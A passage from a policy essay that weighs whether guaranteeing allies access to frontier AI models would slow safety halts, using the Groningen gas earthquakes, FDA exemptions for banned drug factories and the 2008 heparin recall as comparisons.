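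A government that resists pressure for tariffs may lose votes and some of its factories, but an official who resists pressure to halt a dangerous model may let an attack happen. A charge on every use of the clause is therefore more reasonable for tariffs than for AI. Such a charge does work even when outsiders cannot see a government's reasons. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements between governments that have private information about the pressure they are under. A fixed charge discourages governments that do not badly want an exception. But a government can want a tariff concession more than it fears a jailbreak, so its willingness to pay the charge is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

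### Gas and earthquakes in Groningen

The Groningen gas field in the north of the Netherlands is the closest case to a supplier that kept operating despite a known danger. Its gas heated most of the country. Customers in Germany, Belgium and France also had equipment designed for this unusually low-energy gas and could not easily switch to another field. Extraction caused earthquakes. The strongest so far, of magnitude 3.6, struck near the village of Huizinge in August 2012. The province had already had more than 600 earthquakes by then, according to the Dutch House of Representatives (2023).

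In January 2013 the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, advised cutting extraction as far and as fast as was realistic. Henk Kamp, the economic affairs minister, sent the advice to parliament on January 25 (Eerste Kamer, 2023). He then ordered further studies without reducing extraction, which rose that year to 54 billion cubic metres, considerably more than in the years before.

*Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the parliamentary inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen, records what happened inside the government in unusual detail, drawing on 69 public hearings, 126 preliminary interviews and more than 600,000 documents. In May 2013 GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the ministry that production would be high that year and that there was still time to influence it. Civil servants replied in June that GasTerra could carry on. The company's supervisory board, which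 included a government representative, later gave it ten out of ten for its sales that year.

The ministry's main public defence was security of supply, which the committee calls a smokescreen. In November 2012 GasTerra had told civil servants that 20 billion cubic metres of other gas a year could be brought to Groningen quality, which would have allowed a large cut in production. The civil servants did not tell the minister. The regulator could not work out for itself how much gas the country needed. Successive heads of the regulator told the committee that a smaller field would have closed at once after such strong earthquakes.

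This case shows the demand for stronger evidence. Kamp wanted more studies before deciding. A year later he proposed a limit of 40 billion cubic metres, but the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, insisted on a higher one. Dijsselbloem told the inquiry that the regulator's reasoning had not impressed him. The cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. The committee also concludes that those involved deliberately limited research into the field, so the pressure seems to have affected both what people tried to find out and how they judged it.

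The role of supply contracts in the delay is much less clear. GasTerra had signed foreign contracts to sell as much gas as possible beyond what the Dutch needed, and it had to supply those customers. But the state also earned €15.3 billion from natural gas in 2013, and the committee gives more weight to money than to any duty to foreign buyers. By 2017 the revenue had fallen to €3.2 billion. When the cabinet decided in 2018 to end extraction, stopping cost it far less, but another strong earthquake and a court ruling had also increased the pressure to act.

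### Drugs from banned factories

A country can also keep accepting an unsafe product without a contract to buy it. *Threat in your medicine cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose and colleagues, 2025) describes how three American inspectors arrived unannounced at a Sun Pharma factory in western India in 2022 and examined it for two weeks. The FDA banned the factory's exports to the United States but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs.

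The news organisation ProPublica investigated these exemptions for 14 months and found that the FDA had made similar exceptions for more than 20 banned foreign factories since 2013. The exceptions covered at least 150 drugs or their ingredients, including antibiotics, chemotherapy and epilepsy drugs. The agency said it was preventing shortages and that it required safeguards, such as outside supervision of the factories. It did not regularly test the exempted drugs, and most doctors and patients did not know the drugs were exempted.

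The evidence that the exempted drugs harmed patients is weaker than the evidence that they were risky. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints in the FDA's files about exempted drugs from three of the factories, citing about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. A complaint does not establish that the drug caused the harm, and the published summary includes neither a comparable figure for drugs from factories in good standing nor an estimate of how many patients a shortage would have harmed. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than two decades, said the agency believed the drugs were safe and had to "deal with the hand we were dealt".

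An exemption of this kind can be sensible because it keeps the ban for drugs that patients can get elsewhere and relaxes it for those they can't. But an exemption meant for a shortage can easily become permanent. Inspectors returned to the Sun factory in June 2025, 11 years after they first found serious problems there, and ProPublica reports that the failings were practically identical. The FDA kept the ban and continued to allow the exempted drugs.

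In a letter to the US Food and Drug Administration, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2025) describe a tension between its offices. Inspectors recommended import bans, but the agency's drug centre, which is also responsible for preventing shortages, made exceptions. The office deciding on exceptions therefore had to answer for shortages that a ban could cause, even though no supplier had a contractual right to the American market.

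### The heparin recall

The FDA also delayed a recall in 2008, with a better result. The drug was heparin, a blood thinner that doctors need for dialysis and heart surgery. The American company Baxter supplied about half the heparin used in the United States. From late December 2007, reports arrived of patients whose blood pressure fell sharply after a large, fast dose. Baxter recalled nine batches on January 17, but reports about other batches kept coming.

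By February 11 there were about 350 reports, around 40% of them apparently serious. They included four deaths that nobody could yet link to the drug. Baxter stopped making its large vials, but those already in distribution stayed on the market. According to the transcript of an FDA (2008) briefing that day, a recall would have caused "an immediate and severe shortage". The agency advised doctors to use the lowest dose they could and to give it slowly.

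Meanwhile, FDA staff worked with APP, the other main manufacturer, to find out how much more heparin it could produce. On February 28, with APP able to supply the whole market, Baxter recalled nearly all its heparin. By then there had been 448 reports of adverse reactions, perhaps with some duplicates, according to a second FDA (2008) briefing. These included 21 deaths from all causes, four of them with symptoms resembling the allergic reactions.

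Nobody can say how many of those patients an earlier recall would have saved. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that the FDA could not link any death to contaminated heparin, partly because the patients were already so ill. It also confirms that officials helped with recalls once they had determined there would be no shortage.

The 17-day delay looks defensible because some patients could not have had dialysis or surgery without heparin, and the FDA used the time to reduce the most dangerous kind of use and to find a substitute. In the model's terms, the chance of danger was already high on February 11, but so was the harm from interrupting supply. The recall became possible when that harm fell, and no guarantee to Baxter affected the timing.

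### Contracts and dependence

All three cases support the claim that officials are slower to withdraw a product when people depend on it. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a promise to supply it. The FDA had not promised anyone heparin or Indian antibiotics. Groningen's gas was sold under contract, but it also brought in billions of euros and heated millions of homes. The EU countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2021 were its buyers, so they had no supply promise to break.

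This supports the best reply to the objection, which is that dependence creates the pressure with or without a guarantee. If half of Europe's hospitals run on Fable, an American official will hesitate to switch it off even if the US has not guaranteed access.

But a guarantee can increase that dependence. A hospital with an assured supply has less reason to pay for a second supplier or to keep its staff practised in working without the AI. From 2010, for example, GasTerra treated the legal limit on production as a sales target and persuaded power stations to switch to Groningen gas. This helped create the need that officials later cited as a reason not to cut production.

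In the model, dependence raises the cost of interruption, C, rather than the penalty, K. Suppose that after two years under a guarantee, hospitals have dropped their fallbacks and C has risen from 2 to 6. Even with no penalty, the official now waits until the chance of danger reaches 6%, a higher threshold than he first had with a penalty of 3. Older models and second suppliers would bring C back down, which waiving the penalty does not do.

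It is hard to know how much extra dependence a guarantee would cause. Many businesses adopt useful products without any promise of supply, and when Fable was three days old, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If people will rely on these models anyway, an agreement that requires hospitals to keep a fallback could leave those hospitals less dependent than they would be without the agreement.

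### Whether a carve-out makes halting easier

Even without an access agreement, an American official who cuts off an ally's access to a model can expect accusations of bad faith, and the ally may start looking for Chinese or European alternatives. An agreement with a clear exception for safety withdrawals could reduce this backlash. The official could show that the halt complied with the agreement by pointing to the clause the ally had signed and to a reviewer's finding that the evidence met its terms.

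Rosendorff and Milner explain this tolerance in trade agreements by self-interest, since each country may want to use the escape clause itself. Denmark lacks that reason to tolerate a halt because it has no frontier model of its own to halt. But it has another reason, which is that a jailbroken model could be used against Danish hospitals as easily as American ones.

A carve-out could also make officials more hesitant to halt a model if they read its list of dangers as complete. An official who sees a model do something alarming that isn't on the list would face the full penalty for halting it, and might wait for a listed danger. The agreement needs to allow a short provisional halt for unlisted dangers without penalty, even though a government could occasionally abuse it.

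The halting of Fable in June 2026 cannot show how officials would behave if the losses from a withdrawal fell on them. Nobody in Washington was visibly reluctant, which seems to contradict the objection, but no guarantee was in force and others bore the losses. The episode does show that a government with little at stake can act on weak evidence.

Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, wanted more evidence. In its statement that night, it argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a widely used commercial product, and that the same standard would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models, under a process grounded in technical facts. On the public evidence, Anthropic was largely right about this jailbreak. Still, its reaction is what the objection to access guarantees predicts from a decision-maker that stands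 to lose from a halt, and a developer bound by foreign contracts would have even more to lose.

### Access as a reward

Some proposals for international agreements use access to encourage halts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. To import them, a country would have to accept the rules, including pre-approval of risky training runs as the system developed.

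Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds the threat that countries outside the coalition would be denied supervised chips and could have their AI services banned from members' markets.

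Such a bargain reverses the incentive in the model. It penalizes a country for refusing a halt, so a country that wants to keep its access has a reason to accept one on weaker evidence. A modest version could suit Denmark, which would receive guaranteed access to commercial AI models if it agreed beforehand to accept reviewed halts and keep its hospitals' fallbacks working. Washington could then expect fewer protests and less damage when it had to stop an AI model.

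The proposals, though, were designed to stop countries from building more dangerous models, not for emergency halts of models already in use. They also reward the country that receives access, but the decision to halt Fable belonged to the country that supplies it. To make the supplier act sooner, an agreement would have to reward or protect the supplier as well.

The reward also has to be reliable, because few countries will accept halts in exchange for access that the supplier can withdraw for any reason. A country that has given up its own frontier project in exchange for access has little left to bargain with if the supplier later asks for trade concessions. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so smaller countries would have to trust them not to use access as leverage on other issues.

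### Lobbying by developers

Leicht says one benefit of compute-for-access deals is that American companies would lobby Washington on behalf of their foreign customers. He told 80,000 Hours that an ally might need only one person in the room to ask whether the government really wants to hurt its friends.

He is right about trade disputes. A company that would lose its Danish data centre has a strong reason to oppose a cut-off meant to extract a concession from Denmark, and officials may listen to it more readily than to the Danish ambassador. But the company would have the same contracts at risk if the cut-off were a response to a real danger. Its lobbyists could sincerely argue that the evidence was weak, because people tend to believe their own product is safe, and officials would hear this argument when they had the least time to check it.

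Leicht's argument that a model on open sale at home can't be very dangerous is persuasive on the day of release. But it doesn't cover a serious jailbreak that could turn up three months later, when the model is still on sale everywhere and the foreign contracts are in force.

The wording of those contracts could make the lobbying less dangerous. If Anthropic has promised Denmark only the same access as American customers, it has no reason beyond its ordinary wish to sell the product to oppose a halt that covers Americans too. It does have a reason to oppose an order that cuts off Denmark but leaves the model on sale in the United States, which is the kind of order an ally most needs help opposing. If Anthropic has promised uninterrupted supply with no safety exception, it has a reason to oppose both kinds of order.

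Shell and ExxonMobil, which owned the company that extracted gas at Groningen, kept lobbying to maintain production after the Huizinge earthquake. According to the Committee of Inquiry, Shell feared that once officials accepted that extracting less gas was safer, the reductions would have no natural stopping point. Both companies also opposed a plant that would have used nitrogen to convert other gas to Groningen quality, because it would have made the field easier to close. The government put off the €500 million plant in 2016 and later lacked the capacity it would have provided when it tried to cut extraction. A developer with guaranteed sales abroad might similarly oppose a rule that hospitals keep a competitor's model ready, because the rule would make its own model easier to withdraw.
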